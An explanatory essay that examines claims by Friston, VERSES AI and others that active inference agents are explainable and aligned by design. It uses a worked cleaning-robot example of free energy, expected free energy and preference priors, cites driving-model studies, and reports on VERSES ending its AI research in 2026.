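# Are self-evidencing active inference agents explainable and aligned by design?

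## What is an active inference agent, and what does self-evidencing mean?

Active inference is a framework for modelling how brains, and more recently machines, perceive, learn and act. It emerged from computational neuroscience in the mid-2000s, chiefly through the work of Karl Friston at University College London. Its central claim is that a single objective covers all three activities. An agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, and it makes the model and its observations agree by either revising its estimates or acting on the world. The agent's goals are part of this model rather than a separate component, and the model rates the outcomes the agent should seek as likely.

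That feature has brought the framework into discussions of AI safety. Friston, researchers at the company VERSES AI and others argue that people could read, audit and correct such a machine because its beliefs and goals are explicit, labeled quantities. Few people would say that of a large neural network. The argument conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether a person can read the agent, whether its goals are the right ones, and whether either property lasts when the agent learns its model from data instead of having it written by hand. Judging any of them requires knowing what the model consists of and how it produces actions.

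### The parts of the model

The core of an active inference agent is its generative model, a joint probability distribution over the observations the agent can receive, the hidden states of the world that cause them, and the agent's possible courses of action, called policies. A hidden state is anything in the model that the agent cannot observe and has to infer. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, give the example of a heat source, where the observation is the sensation of warmth and the hidden state is the source's temperature. In this field, a "belief" is a probability distribution and does not imply conscious conviction.

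Some versions of the theory handle continuous quantities such as the position of an arm. The discrete version is easier to follow, since its states, observations and actions each come from a finite list. Engineers call this set-up a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world moves in steps, each state depends only on the previous state and the action, and the agent gets noisy evidence of the state. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which uses active inference to simulate people reading bar charts, sets out the minimum that a designer has to specify: the lists of states and observations, plus four arrays of numbers conventionally called A, B, C and D.

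A cleaning robot in a single room illustrates all four. The room is either dirty or clean. The camera reading is either "mess seen" or "no mess seen". The robot can clean or do nothing.

- D holds the initial beliefs, the probability of each hidden state before any evidence arrives. The robot starts with 0.9 on dirty and 0.1 on clean.
- A is the likelihood, the probability of each observation in each state. The camera is right 95% of the time, so a dirty room gives "mess seen" with probability 0.95 and a clean room gives it with probability 0.05.
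- B holds the transitions, the probability of each next state for every present state and action. Cleaning leaves the room clean with probability 0.9, whatever its condition before. Doing nothing leaves the room as it was.
- C is the preference prior, a distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent is to bring about. The robot's C puts 0.9 on "no mess seen" and 0.1 on "mess seen".

C describes how things should be, whereas the other three arrays describe how things are and experience can show them to be wrong. If the camera really errs one time in five, for example, then A is mistaken. Yet C takes the same mathematical form as a prediction, which Da Costa and colleagues call an optimism bias. The model assigns higher probability to preferred sensations, and this makes the policies that lead to them more plausible. Da Costa and colleagues treat some preferences of living creatures,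 such as a body temperature of about 37°C, as innate and fixed. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, so a machine's designer has to fix C in advance, and that the literature has hardly examined how to do this.

The model is also distinct from the world it describes, which researchers call the generative process. Goldwyn and colleagues deliberately make the two differ in their simulations. The environment shifts each chart reading towards the nearest tick on the axis, but the agent's A contains no such shift, so the agent misreads the chart and cannot allow for the error. Similarly, the 95% in the robot's A describes a camera, and it can be false even if all the robot's later arithmetic is correct.

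### Surprise, evidence and free energy

Surprise, in the technical sense used here, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, −ln p(o). Before the robot acts, its model gives "mess seen" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so that observation has a surprise of 0.151. "No mess seen" has the remaining probability of 0.14 and a surprise of 1.966. Model evidence is the probability p(o) that the model gives to the observations received, so higher evidence means lower surprise.

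Suppose that the camera reports no mess. By Bayes' rule the probability that the room is dirty falls from 0.9 to 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32. With two states this takes one line. In a realistic model the denominator is a sum over every combination of states, policies and parameters, and nobody can compute it. Active inference therefore borrows a method from statistics. The agent holds an approximate belief q(s) about the hidden state and adjusts it to make a computable quantity, the variational free energy F, as small as possible:

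F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

E_q is an average under the belief q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical, so F is an upper bound on the surprise, −ln p(o). If the robot ignored the reading and kept its belief in dirty at 0.9, F would be 2.701. Moving the belief to 0.32 lowers F to 1.966, which equals the surprise, so no other belief gives a lower F. In active inference, perception is this process of changing beliefs to lower F.

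F is also the sum of two parts, complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is the distance the belief has moved from the prior, which is 0.968 for the robot's updated belief. Inaccuracy measures how badly the belief accounts for the reading, and it is 0.998. Moving the belief further from the prior therefore lowers F only if inaccuracy falls by more than complexity rises. Nothing described so far is specific to active inference, since machine-learning researchers have long maximised the same quantity with its sign reversed, which they call the evidence lower bound.

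Learning uses the same objective but happens more slowly. In the discrete case, Da Costa and colleagues show that the agent learns A by counting. It keeps a tally for every pairing of state and observation, and after each trial it adds to the tallies in proportion to its belief about which state it was in. After the reading above, the robot would add 0.32 to "dirty room, no mess seen" and 0.68 to "clean room, no mess seen". The new A is the tallies rescaled so that each state's entries sum to one. Structure learning, in which the agent infers from data which variables its model should contain and how they connect, is slower still. Da Costa and colleagues described it as an open area of research in 2020.

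### From beliefs to an action

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations that have already arrived. Planning needs a score for observations that have not, and active inference uses the expected free energy of a policy, G, where lower is better:

G(policy) = KL[Q(o | policy) || C(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

Q(o | policy) is the agent's forecast of its observations if it follows the policy. The first term, risk, is the divergence between that forecast and the preferences in C. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observation would be even if the hidden state were known, measured by the entropy H (average surprise) and averaged over the states the policy is likely to bring about. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the same formula in matrix form, where G is computed from only A, C and the predicted states, which B supplies. For a policy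 of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

If the robot cleans, B predicts a clean room with probability 0.9. Applying A to that prediction gives "no mess seen" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The risk is 0.86 ln(0.86/0.9) + 0.14 ln(0.14/0.1), which is −0.039 + 0.047, or 0.008. It is small because the forecast nearly matches the preference. The ambiguity is the entropy of a camera that is right 95% of the time, 0.199, and it is the same in a clean room as in a dirty one. If the robot does nothing, the room stays dirty with probability 0.9, and the probability of "no mess seen" is only 0.14. The risk is then 0.14 ln(0.14/0.9) + 0.86 ln(0.86/0.1), which is −0.261 + 1.851, or 1.590.

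| | Clean | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the room ends up clean | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "no mess seen" | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Risk | 0.008 | 1.590 |
| Ambiguity | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Expected free energy G | 0.207 | 1.789 |
| Probability of choice at precision 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The last row comes from a softmax rule, which makes the probability of each policy proportional to exp(−γG). The precision, γ, sets how strongly differences in G affect the choice. At precision 1 the two weights are 0.813 and 0.167, so the probability of cleaning is 0.813 / 0.980, or about 83%. At precision 0 the two policies are equally likely, and at precision 2 the probability of cleaning rises to 96%. Goldwyn and colleagues allow the designer either to draw a policy at random from these probabilities or to take the most probable one. At precision 1, the robot sits idle about one time in six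 under the first method and always cleans under the second. Fuller versions of the rule add a term for habit and a term for how well each policy explains the observations so far, but this robot's rule has neither.

The difference of 1.582 between the two actions comes entirely from risk. Ambiguity affects the choice when actions differ in how much they let the agent find out, and the standard example is switching on a light in the dark. If the robot's camera were right only half the time with the lights off, its ambiguity there would be 0.693, and a policy that lit the room first would reduce it to 0.199. G can equivalently be written as the expected surprise of the outcomes as measured by C, minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. For the robot this is 0.413 − 0.206 for cleaning and 1.995 − 0.206 for doing nothing, so looking at the room afterwards would be equally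 informative in both cases. Some versions add a third term. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) includes a novelty term, which favours policies whose results would teach the agent about the parameters of its own model, such as the entries of A.

Planning further ahead takes more computation because the number of policies multiplies with every step. Torresan and colleagues' agents move through a grid of only nine squares, but choosing among four moves at each of four steps gives them 256 policies. Da Costa and colleagues suggest dropping a policy as soon as its G becomes much worse than the best policy's so far, but concede that this does not work for long horizons.

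A common variant, used in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) and by Torresan and colleagues, puts the preferences on hidden states instead of observations. The ambiguity term is unchanged, and the risk becomes KL[Q(s | policy) || C(s)]. If the robot's C put 0.9 on a clean room, cleaning would have no risk, its G would be 0.199 against 1.956 for the alternative, and the probability of cleaning would be 85%. With a good camera, the two versions give similar results. They differ when something such as a cover over the lens changes the picture but not the room, because the robot then prefers a picture without mess under the first version and a room without mess under the second. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) call the two versions "risk over observations" and "risk over states", and they find no agreed root definition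 in the literature from which the various forms of G follow. The name "expected free energy" is also loose, since G is not strictly the free energy that the agent will register later, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) acknowledges.

### Self-evidencing

The term "self-evidencing" comes from the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel used it in 1965 for an explanation whose support includes the very fact that it explains. Jakob Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* (2016) brought it into neuroscience with an example adapted from Peter Lipton. Someone sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a burglar has been about. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. This circularity is harmless until somebody suggests that hoaxers made the print. The burglar hypothesis can't settle that question, which requires independent evidence.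 Hohwy concludes that such a circle creates an "evidentiary boundary" beyond which everything has to be inferred, and that the inference cannot confirm the evidence it rests on. In the same way, the cleaning robot has to infer whatever lies beyond its camera data, and that inference cannot confirm the data.

Hohwy assumes the theory that the brain does nothing except minimise the error in its predictions, and asks what follows. A model that explains away its sensory input raises the evidence for itself, so on this theory the brain is self-evidencing. The brain can also do this through action, by seeking out the input that its model predicts, as when a person who already suspects a burglar walks to the window to look for a footprint. Hohwy quotes Friston's 2010 statement that minimising surprise amounts to "maximizing the sensory evidence for an agent's existence", if one regards the agent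 as a model of its world.

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, applies "self-evidencing" not only to brains but to every system that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states. His example is a drop of oil in a cup of water. Someone could measure its diameter every three minutes, whereas a drop of ink would disperse and leave nothing to measure. On this account, anything that persists must keep moving towards the states in which one would typically find it, and surprise measures how untypical a state is. The free energy principle is the broad claim that one can describe any system that persists as if it minimised surprise. Researchers at VERSES still use "self-evidencing" in this wide sense. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, 2025) treats the identity of a thing as a constant process of reconfiguring itself under change.

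Proponents of active inference warn against reading surprise minimisation as a recipe for survival. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) first says that minimising surprise lets agents adapt and survive, then adds in brackets that strictly it is "the other way around", meaning that agents that survive can always be read as maximising the evidence for their models. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) says that the principle starts from the question "if things exist, what must they do?" and calls it almost tautological. The paper compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) openly presents it as a tautology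 that the most likely behaviour maximises model evidence.

A description that fits an oil drop gives little assurance of safety. It would fit a harmful machine that persists as well as a helpful one, and it doesn't tell us whether a person could interpret either. Any assurance has to come from a separate step, in which an engineer writes down a particular generative model and builds a machine that minimises free energy under it. Proponents make this distinction clear; *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) presents writing the model as the point where the principle becomes practically interesting. For such a machine, self-evidencing means only that it acts to bring about observations that its model, including C, rates as likely. This need not involve self-preservation. The cleaning robot's model has no state for a flat battery or an off switch, so the robot's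 calculation does not include its own continuation.

The phrase about C is crucial. Champion and colleagues object that the literature often uses the symbol P(o) both for what the agent's model of the world predicts and for what the agent prefers, though the two are seldom the same. In the dirty room, a reading of "mess seen" has a surprise of 0.151 under the robot's forecast and 2.303 under its C. If the robot minimised expected surprise under its forecasts alone, cleaning and doing nothing would both score 0.405, because cleaning makes "no mess seen" 86% likely and doing nothing makes "mess seen" 86% likely. A robot that confidently expects mess and finds it has plenty of evidence for its model of the room. Its only reason to clean is the 0.9 that a designer assigned to "no mess seen" in C.

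## Who says these agents are explainable and aligned by design, and what exactly do they claim?

Anyone with access to the cleaning robot's program can look up the 0.9 in C and see why the robot cleans. The case for explainability by design starts from that kind of access. In June 2023 Albarracin and colleagues wrote that "at one level" committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because an observer can directly see the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. They add that neuroscientists value active inference because it likewise lets them explain behaviour and brain responses in terms of underlying beliefs.

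Proponents contrast these agents with deep neural networks, which learn by adjusting their internal parameters to fit large amounts of data. Nobody labels those parameters, so a designer or auditor who wants the reason for a decision has to reconstruct it afterwards. In an active inference agent, proponents say, the quantities a person would cite to explain a choice are the ones the agent used to make it. If this is right, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation behind the decision and is not just a plausible story.

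Albarracin and colleagues limit the claim in two ways. They make it only "at one level", and spend most of their paper on the subtler problem of how an agent might infer and report its own states of mind. They also limit it to users or stakeholders who are "fluent in the operation of such models", which would usually exclude hospital patients and loan applicants.

The company's own wording is bolder. On the paper's date, VERSES AI announced a "landmark research paper" in *VERSES Publishes Breakthrough Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) and noted that European legislators were targeting large language models for their lack of explainability. It planned to make the new architecture demonstrable in Genius, its software platform, which was due later that year. The release's legal notice lists the risk that active inference "will not be widely applied" to explainable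 AI, though listed companies routinely attach such notices. The company makes its strongest claims on its research page, where it calls safety "an intrinsic part of our design" and writes that its safeguards "prevent misalignment". It bases this on Bayesian reasoning making decisions more predictable and auditable, but that would be equally true of an agent with bad goals.

Three research documents make the case more carefully. The white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022, revised January 2024) proposes a network of people and machines that share parts of their models. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the framework from assumptions about the physics of living things and calls it "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin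 and colleagues, April 2026), a paper about how to measure agency in AI systems, restates the explainability claim. *Normative active inference* (2025) makes a narrower proposal about AI agents that follow the law.

Between them, these authors make six claims, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the next.

| Claim | Who makes it | How they offer it |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of the model carry labels that a person can read | Albarracin and colleagues; Friston and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues | As a fact about how such agents are built |
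| The agent represents its own uncertainty | The same three groups | As a fact about how such agents are built |
| The agent can report on itself | Albarracin and colleagues | As a proposed design, with small precedents |
| Changing a written preference changes behaviour | Da Costa and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues; *Normative active inference* | As a result for small models and a prospect for governance |
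| Expected free energy makes action cautious | Da Costa and colleagues | As a mathematical result |
| Agents that share a model share goals | Friston and colleagues; less directly, VERSES AI | As established theory without a working demonstration |

### Labels, uncertainty and self-report

Wilson and colleagues give the fullest account of how the labels are useful. They follow the philosopher Donald Davidson in holding that to explain an action is to identify the beliefs and desires that caused it. In their reading, an active inference agent stores these separately, with beliefs in its probabilities over hidden states and desires in C. An observer can then trace how updated beliefs lead, through expected free energy, to the choice of policy and the action. For the cleaning robot, the chain runs from its belief that the room is dirty, through the scores for cleaning and idling, to an 83% chance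 of cleaning.

They also conclude that, since the agent always applies the same decision rule, strange behaviour must come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or mistaken assumptions in the model. This gives an auditor a short list of places to look. The conclusion holds for a small agent whose arithmetic is exact. If the agent approximates, the error may instead lie in the approximation, and Wilson and colleagues themselves describe the agent as optimal only relative to its model and its computational limits.

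They write that active inference has "an unusually strong basis" for explainability, and they cite a 2021 psychology article arguing that such architectures have "intrinsic interpretability". Albarracin, Constant, Friston and Ramstead wrote that article, and three of them also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Nobody in the 2026 experiment tries to explain or predict an agent's behaviour by reading its model. The claim about labels therefore rests on inspecting the mathematics, which is reasonable for an agent with two states and two actions. It also depends on each variable standing for something a person recognises. Wilson and colleagues say this feature enhances explainability in well-structured models, but they don't show that every active inference model has it.

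The white paper puts more weight on uncertainty. Friston and colleagues point out that the parts of such an agent pass each other the parameters of probability distributions, which include a measure of confidence by construction. They distinguish noise in the measurement (a blurred image), doubt about what the image shows (a duck or a rabbit), and doubt about the model itself (what rabbits look like). An agent that represents all three can act to reduce whichever matters most. They write that users of other AI systems "have no way of knowing how confident they are".

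That last statement is too sweeping, because an ordinary image classifier gives a probability for each label and a language model gives one for each possible next word. Albarracin and colleagues are more exact when they write that most machine learning fails to represent uncertainty "about the parameters and weights". Active inference does represent that uncertainty, but so do Bayesian neural networks, which put distributions over their weights.

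A represented uncertainty can also be wrong. After a "no mess seen" reading, the robot's belief that the room is dirty falls to 0.32, assuming the camera errs one time in twenty. If the camera really errs one time in five, the correct figure is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. An auditor who looked up the robot's confidence would find a precise, correctly computed number that makes the room look probably clean when it is probably dirty. Wilson and colleagues accept this possibility when they write that an agent can have a model of the world even if the model is incorrect, but correctness matters a good deal to someone who has to rely on the agent.

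The claim about self-report is the least developed of the six. Albarracin and colleagues propose an agent in which higher levels of the model treat the inferences of lower levels as data, and an interface, possibly a large language model, turns the result into ordinary language. They write that proof of concept "is already at hand" and point to a 2019 model by Smith and colleagues that could report its emotional states. Their own paper contains no working system and no test with users, and they write only that the architecture "would include" the interface. They also hedge in places, as when they describe an agent that "is or seems capable of introspection". VERSES AI kept some of this caution in its press release, where Albarracin speaks of "exciting potential", but used the word "breakthrough" in the headline.

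### Preferences, caution and shared goals

The claims so far are about interpreting an agent. The argument for alignment depends on the claims about preferences, caution and shared goals, which are about what the agent will do.

Da Costa and colleagues base their "recipe" on the point that a user can write an agent's commitments and goals into its model. The agent consists entirely of a prediction model and a preference model, so any difference in behaviour between two agents must come from a difference in one of the two. For example, swapping the two entries in the robot's C, so that it prefers to see mess, reduces the probability of cleaning from 83% to 17%. Setting both entries to 0.5 makes it 50%, and raising the entry for "no mess seen" to 0.99 makes it 96%. A user can edit these numbers without retraining the robot and compute the effect before switching it on, which isn't possible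 with a typical neural network.

This theorem covers agents whose preferences somebody wrote down, and another result from Da Costa and colleagues counts against reading it more broadly. They prove that any reinforcement learning agent (one that learns to maximise a numerical reward) behaves like an active inference agent under *some* prediction and preference models, which they call "implicit", if it meets their assumptions. An opaque system can therefore count as an active inference agent in this descriptive sense while containing no C for anyone to read or edit. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues similarly cite a proof that all canonical neural networks minimise their free energy. As with the oil drop, such a description gives no assurance of safety.

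Wilson and colleagues extend the claim about preferences to government policy. Their argument uses empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action can influence what it observes next. They compute it for an agent in a T-shaped maze, where cheese and an electric shock are randomly assigned to opposite arms. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start its empowerment is 1 bit, because left and right look the same to it and it has in effect two options. If it goes straight into an arm, it is trapped there and its empowerment falls to 0 bits. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have distinct consequences and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 (about 1.585) bits.

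The researchers conclude from these figures that only physical constraints can control agents with no empowerment, and that the most empowered agents need "internalist governance", which works through their preferences. This conclusion is an argument by analogy, because the simulation contains no regulator, no external constraint and no change of preferences. The measure also suits this purpose badly because it depends heavily on where the agent is standing. A single agent, with the same model and preferences, can go from 1 bit to 0 or 1.585 in one step, so a policy that sorted agents by their scores would have to reclassify them at every move.

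*Normative active inference* is more specific about what a regulator might write. It proposes "context dependent preferences", which would let an agent respond to legal norms in real time. The aim is an agent that behaves lawfully "like we do, more often than not", which is a modest standard and perhaps a realistic one. A simulation supports the construct's "face validity", meaning that the model's behaviour looks like what it is supposed to represent. This falls far short of showing that a deployed agent would obey a statute.

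The claim about caution has the firmest mathematical basis. Da Costa and colleagues show that minimising risk leads agents to avoid disfavoured courses of events, and they recommend it for tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as robot-assisted surgery. Risk measures how far the agent's forecast departs from C, so an outcome with almost no probability under C adds a large penalty once the agent gives it any real chance.

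Suppose the cleaning robot could break a vase, and C assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a clean room, 0.099 to leftover mess and 0.001 to a broken vase. Working fast, the robot leaves the room clean 95% of the time and breaks the vase 5% of the time. Working slowly, it never breaks the vase but leaves some mess 15% of the time. If it can see each outcome without error, so that ambiguity is zero, the fast method scores 0.247 and the slow method 0.014. The robot favours the slow method, which has the lower score, although it cleans the room less often.

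If the designer instead puts 0.05 on both leftover mess and a broken vase, the scores become 0.051 for the fast method and 0.116 for the slow one, and the robot favours the fast method. The robot was cautious before only because someone had decided that a broken vase was much worse than leftover mess. If the model has no outcome for the vase, the robot can't be cautious about breaking it. Calling expected free energy "risk-averse" is technically accurate, but a buyer of surgical robots could easily take the phrase to mean more than the mathematics supports.

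The boldest claim is that agents with a common model will have common goals. Friston and colleagues illustrate model sharing with a person locked in a large dark room, who feels a tail, then legs, then a trunk, and infers an elephant. Six people in the room could infer this sooner by telling each other what they feel, because they share the notions of a trunk and a leg. In the white paper, they extend this to any group of interacting self-evidencing agents, arguing that the agents will come to share a generative model, or at least parts of one, because each gains evidence by being able to predict the others. Shared goals then "emerge from shared narratives", which shared models provide.

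The elephant example supports only half of this. It shows how agents can come to agree about what is in the room, which for the robot means sharing A, B and D. Goals are specified in C. Two cleaning robots with identical A, B and D but opposite preferences would agree about whether the room was dirty, and each could calculate the exact probability that the other would clean it. One would clean with probability 0.83 and the other with probability 0.17. To share goals, the agents would also have to share C, which they don't need to do to predict each other.

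Friston and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulties. They want to avoid predator-prey equilibria and the loss of a healthy diversity of views, and they mention simulations in which agents that prefer certain partners form echo chambers. They write that explicit models "may help" to find and measure bias, but that the approach does not remove the dangers of biased data and that narrowly technical means cannot resolve such concerns. In their development plan, they rate the theory of shared intelligence as "established", but even a proof of principle, meaning working software, as "aspirational", on a timescale of eight years.

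### Company ties and the end of VERSES's AI work

Much of this literature comes from people connected with one company, VERSES. The 2023 explainability paper's seven authors all list the company's research lab among their affiliations, and VERSES paid for open access. According to the press release, Albarracin was the company's director of product and Ramstead its director of research; a third author, Gabriel René, was its founder and chief executive. The paper's conflict of interest statement mentions only their membership of an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers working group, whose standards the paper recommends for scaling up the approach. The white paper's twenty authors also all list the VERSES lab, thirteen of them alongside a university or research institute.

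The 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues is more independent. None of its four authors lists VERSES as an affiliation, although Zhao worked at another company, Common Sense Machines, and the funding included a grant from the finance firm G-Research and a Microsoft fellowship. Wilson and colleagues, including Friston, declared no competing interests in April 2026, when Friston was still chief science officer of VERSES. Such ties don't affect the arithmetic, which any reader can check, but they matter for judgements that readers have to take on trust, such as the "established" rating in the white paper.

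In February 2026 VERSES AI announced that René and his co-founder Dan Mapes, who both co-wrote the white paper, had resigned for personal reasons. On 18 June 2026 it announced that it would discontinue its AI research and development, citing limited capital, the state of its product and the time it would need to reach revenue. Four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. Friston resigned, as did the president and the chief technology officer, who had disagreed with the board over matters including unpaid wages. The company announced no buyer for the research and no successor to run it. The next day Cboe Canada suspended trading in the shares and began to review the listing, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026). VERSES gave financial reasons, which are not evidence against the six claims, but it is no longer trying to demonstrate explainability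 in a commercial product, as it had promised.

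## What can a person learn by reading a hand-built agent's model?

The claim that people can read these agents is easiest to defend for small, handwritten models whose authors named every variable. Even then, whether it holds depends on what "explainable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that people use the related word "interpretable" for different properties. It can mean that each part of a model has a meaning a person can grasp, or that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time and so predict what the model will do. Lipton distinguishes both from post hoc explanation, an account in words, pictures or examples that comes after the decision and may help a user without revealing how the model reached it.

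In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim called for tests of interpretability. In the most demanding test, the intended users work with an explanation while doing their real jobs. A less demanding one gives lay people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output or finding a change that would alter it. The least demanding involves no people and relies on a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree.

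### Tracing one decision

Suppose the cleaning robot's camera shows no mess and the robot starts cleaning anyway. The owner wants to know why, so an auditor opens the model. D set the initial probability of a dirty room at 0.9. In A, the camera errs one time in twenty, so a single clean reading lowered that probability only to 0.32. Given that belief, the robot has a 0.66 chance of seeing no mess next time if it does nothing and a 0.86 chance if it cleans. Cleaning therefore brings it closer to the preferred probability of seeing no mess, which C sets at 0.9.

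| After the reading "no mess seen" | Clean | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next reading is "no mess seen" | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.008 | 0.210 |
| Ambiguity | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Expected free energy G | 0.207 | 0.409 |
| Probability of choice at precision 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The auditor can tell the owner that one clean reading was not enough to overturn the robot's strong initial belief that there was dirt, and that the robot expected cleaning to bring the result closer to the one in C. Ambiguity did not affect the choice because it is the same for both actions. But at precision 1, the same robot with the same belief would have stayed idle 45% of the time, so a full explanation of why it cleaned this time has to include a random draw.

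Beyond answering the owner's question, the trace shows that nothing in the model discourages cleaning. The model leaves out electricity, noise and wear on the carpet, so moderate doubt about the room is enough to start the robot. A designer who thought it cleaned too readily would need to account for these drawbacks by adding an outcome such as "motor running" and giving it a low probability in C.

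The auditor can then work out which entry would have reversed the choice, by changing one at a time and keeping the rest fixed.

| Entry | Written value | Doing nothing scores better once the value falls below |
|---|---|---|
| D: initial probability that the room is dirty | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| B: probability that cleaning leaves the room clean | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| C: preferred probability of "no mess seen" | 0.90 | 0.77 |

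From this, the owner can see that idling would have had the better score if the robot had started with a 0.6 probability of dirt instead of 0.9. To judge whether 0.9 was a sensible starting belief, somebody has to count how often the room really is dirty.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Every number in the robot's model has a plain meaning, but a person who knows the meanings may still be unable to predict what the robot will do. For example, the threshold for D in the table holds only down to about 0.23. Below that, cleaning scores better again.

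In the extreme case, the robot is certain that the room is clean and still slightly prefers to clean it, although most people who had read C would expect it to do nothing. This happens because risk penalises any departure from C, including one that everybody would call an improvement. If the robot does nothing, the forecast for "no mess seen" is 0.95, which overshoots the preferred 0.9 and carries a risk of 0.017. Cleaning leaves the room dirty one time in ten, which lowers the forecast to 0.86 and the risk to 0.008.

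At precision 1 the effect is tiny, 50.2% against 49.8%, but a robot that always took the better-scoring action would clean a spotless room every time. Raising the entry in C to 0.99 fixes this, because the risk becomes 0.248 for cleaning and 0.041 for doing nothing. An auditor would find the anomaly only by doing the arithmetic. With two states and two actions, that takes a few minutes on paper, so this robot meets Lipton's stricter standard, that a person can work through the whole calculation. The parts of a larger model keep their meanings, but there is too much arithmetic to do by hand, so the auditor has to run the model to see what it does.

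*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents a hand-written model of a driver passing a parked vehicle that may hide a pedestrian. Several of the researchers worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company. A table in the paper lists the driver's preferences: a speed near 10 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, an acceleration near zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, a position near the middle of the lane, and an absolute preference for no conflict with the pedestrian.

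A reader can also work out from that table how the agent trades off its preferences. For a bell curve, the penalty for a departure from the mean is the square of the departure divided by twice the variance. Driving 2 metres per second too slowly therefore carries a penalty of 2 units per time step, and so does accelerating or braking at 1 metre per second squared. Anyone who disagrees with this trade-off between progress and comfort can say so before the car moves.

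The beliefs are just as open to change. When the simulated driver had a 20% belief that a pedestrian was behind an obstacle, the car slowed down as it approached, then sped up once the driver could see past the obstacle. When Engström and colleagues set the belief to 0% and changed nothing else, the car kept its speed past the blind spot. When they also let the car move sideways, the driver with the 20% belief edged left for a better view and resolved the doubt at around 2 seconds instead of 3. The driver with the 0% belief went straight on.

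The reckless driver and the careful one have identical preferences, so someone auditing only their goals would pass both. Separate entries for beliefs and preferences make this sort of fault easy to find. The evidence is statistically weak because each plot shows one randomly chosen run of a model whose runs vary, and no pedestrian was present in any of the simulations. The simulations still demonstrate clearly enough that one named number controls one recognisable piece of behaviour.

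A later model from some of the same researchers is a harder case. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it with the same values on a third. The simulated driver adds up a surprise signal, which measures how badly the current plan is serving its preferences, and makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.

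That structure lets Schumann and colleagues break a reaction time into parts. In one run, the car ahead begins to brake at 0.8 seconds. The driver's belief reflects the braking 0.6 seconds later, because small changes in the apparent size of a distant car are too small to perceive. The surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot from one pedal to the other adds 0.2 seconds. The driver's car first slows at 2.2 seconds, 1.4 seconds after the car ahead began to brake. Schumann and colleagues can also explain why the driver braked and stayed in the lane. At this fairly low speed, leaving the lane would have carried a larger penalty than slowing down.

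When an oncoming car drifts straight towards the driver at a medium angle, most people in a British driving simulator crashed, and so did the model in 82.3% of runs. Schumann and colleagues attribute the crashes to the driver's uncertainty about where the other car will go and a built-in expectation that it will return to its lane. When they let the model consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 51.6%. A good part of the problem therefore lay in the model's search for a plan, which a reader could not learn from its entries for beliefs and preferences.

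An auditor who checked only the places Wilson and colleagues list (beliefs, preferences and model assumptions) would miss this part of the cause. Schumann and colleagues make a similar diagnosis when the simulated car fails to settle in the middle of its lane after an emergency. They write that the search "likely" missed the best plan, so even the people who built the model had to infer the cause from the run.

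### Asking the agent for its reasons

A table of preferences doesn't help a passenger who wants to know in a sentence why the car swerved. Albarracin and colleagues propose having the agent itself give such explanations, using a three-level model from research on attention and self-awareness.

At the first level, the agent infers the state of the world and chooses actions, as the cleaning robot does. The second level uses the first level's beliefs about hidden states as its data, instead of camera readings, and infers what the agent is paying attention to. The third level infers whether the agent is aware of where its attention is, using the second level's conclusions as data. The upper levels also act on the levels below. They can change a precision attached to A, which sets how much weight a reading carries, and this is how the theory represents attention.

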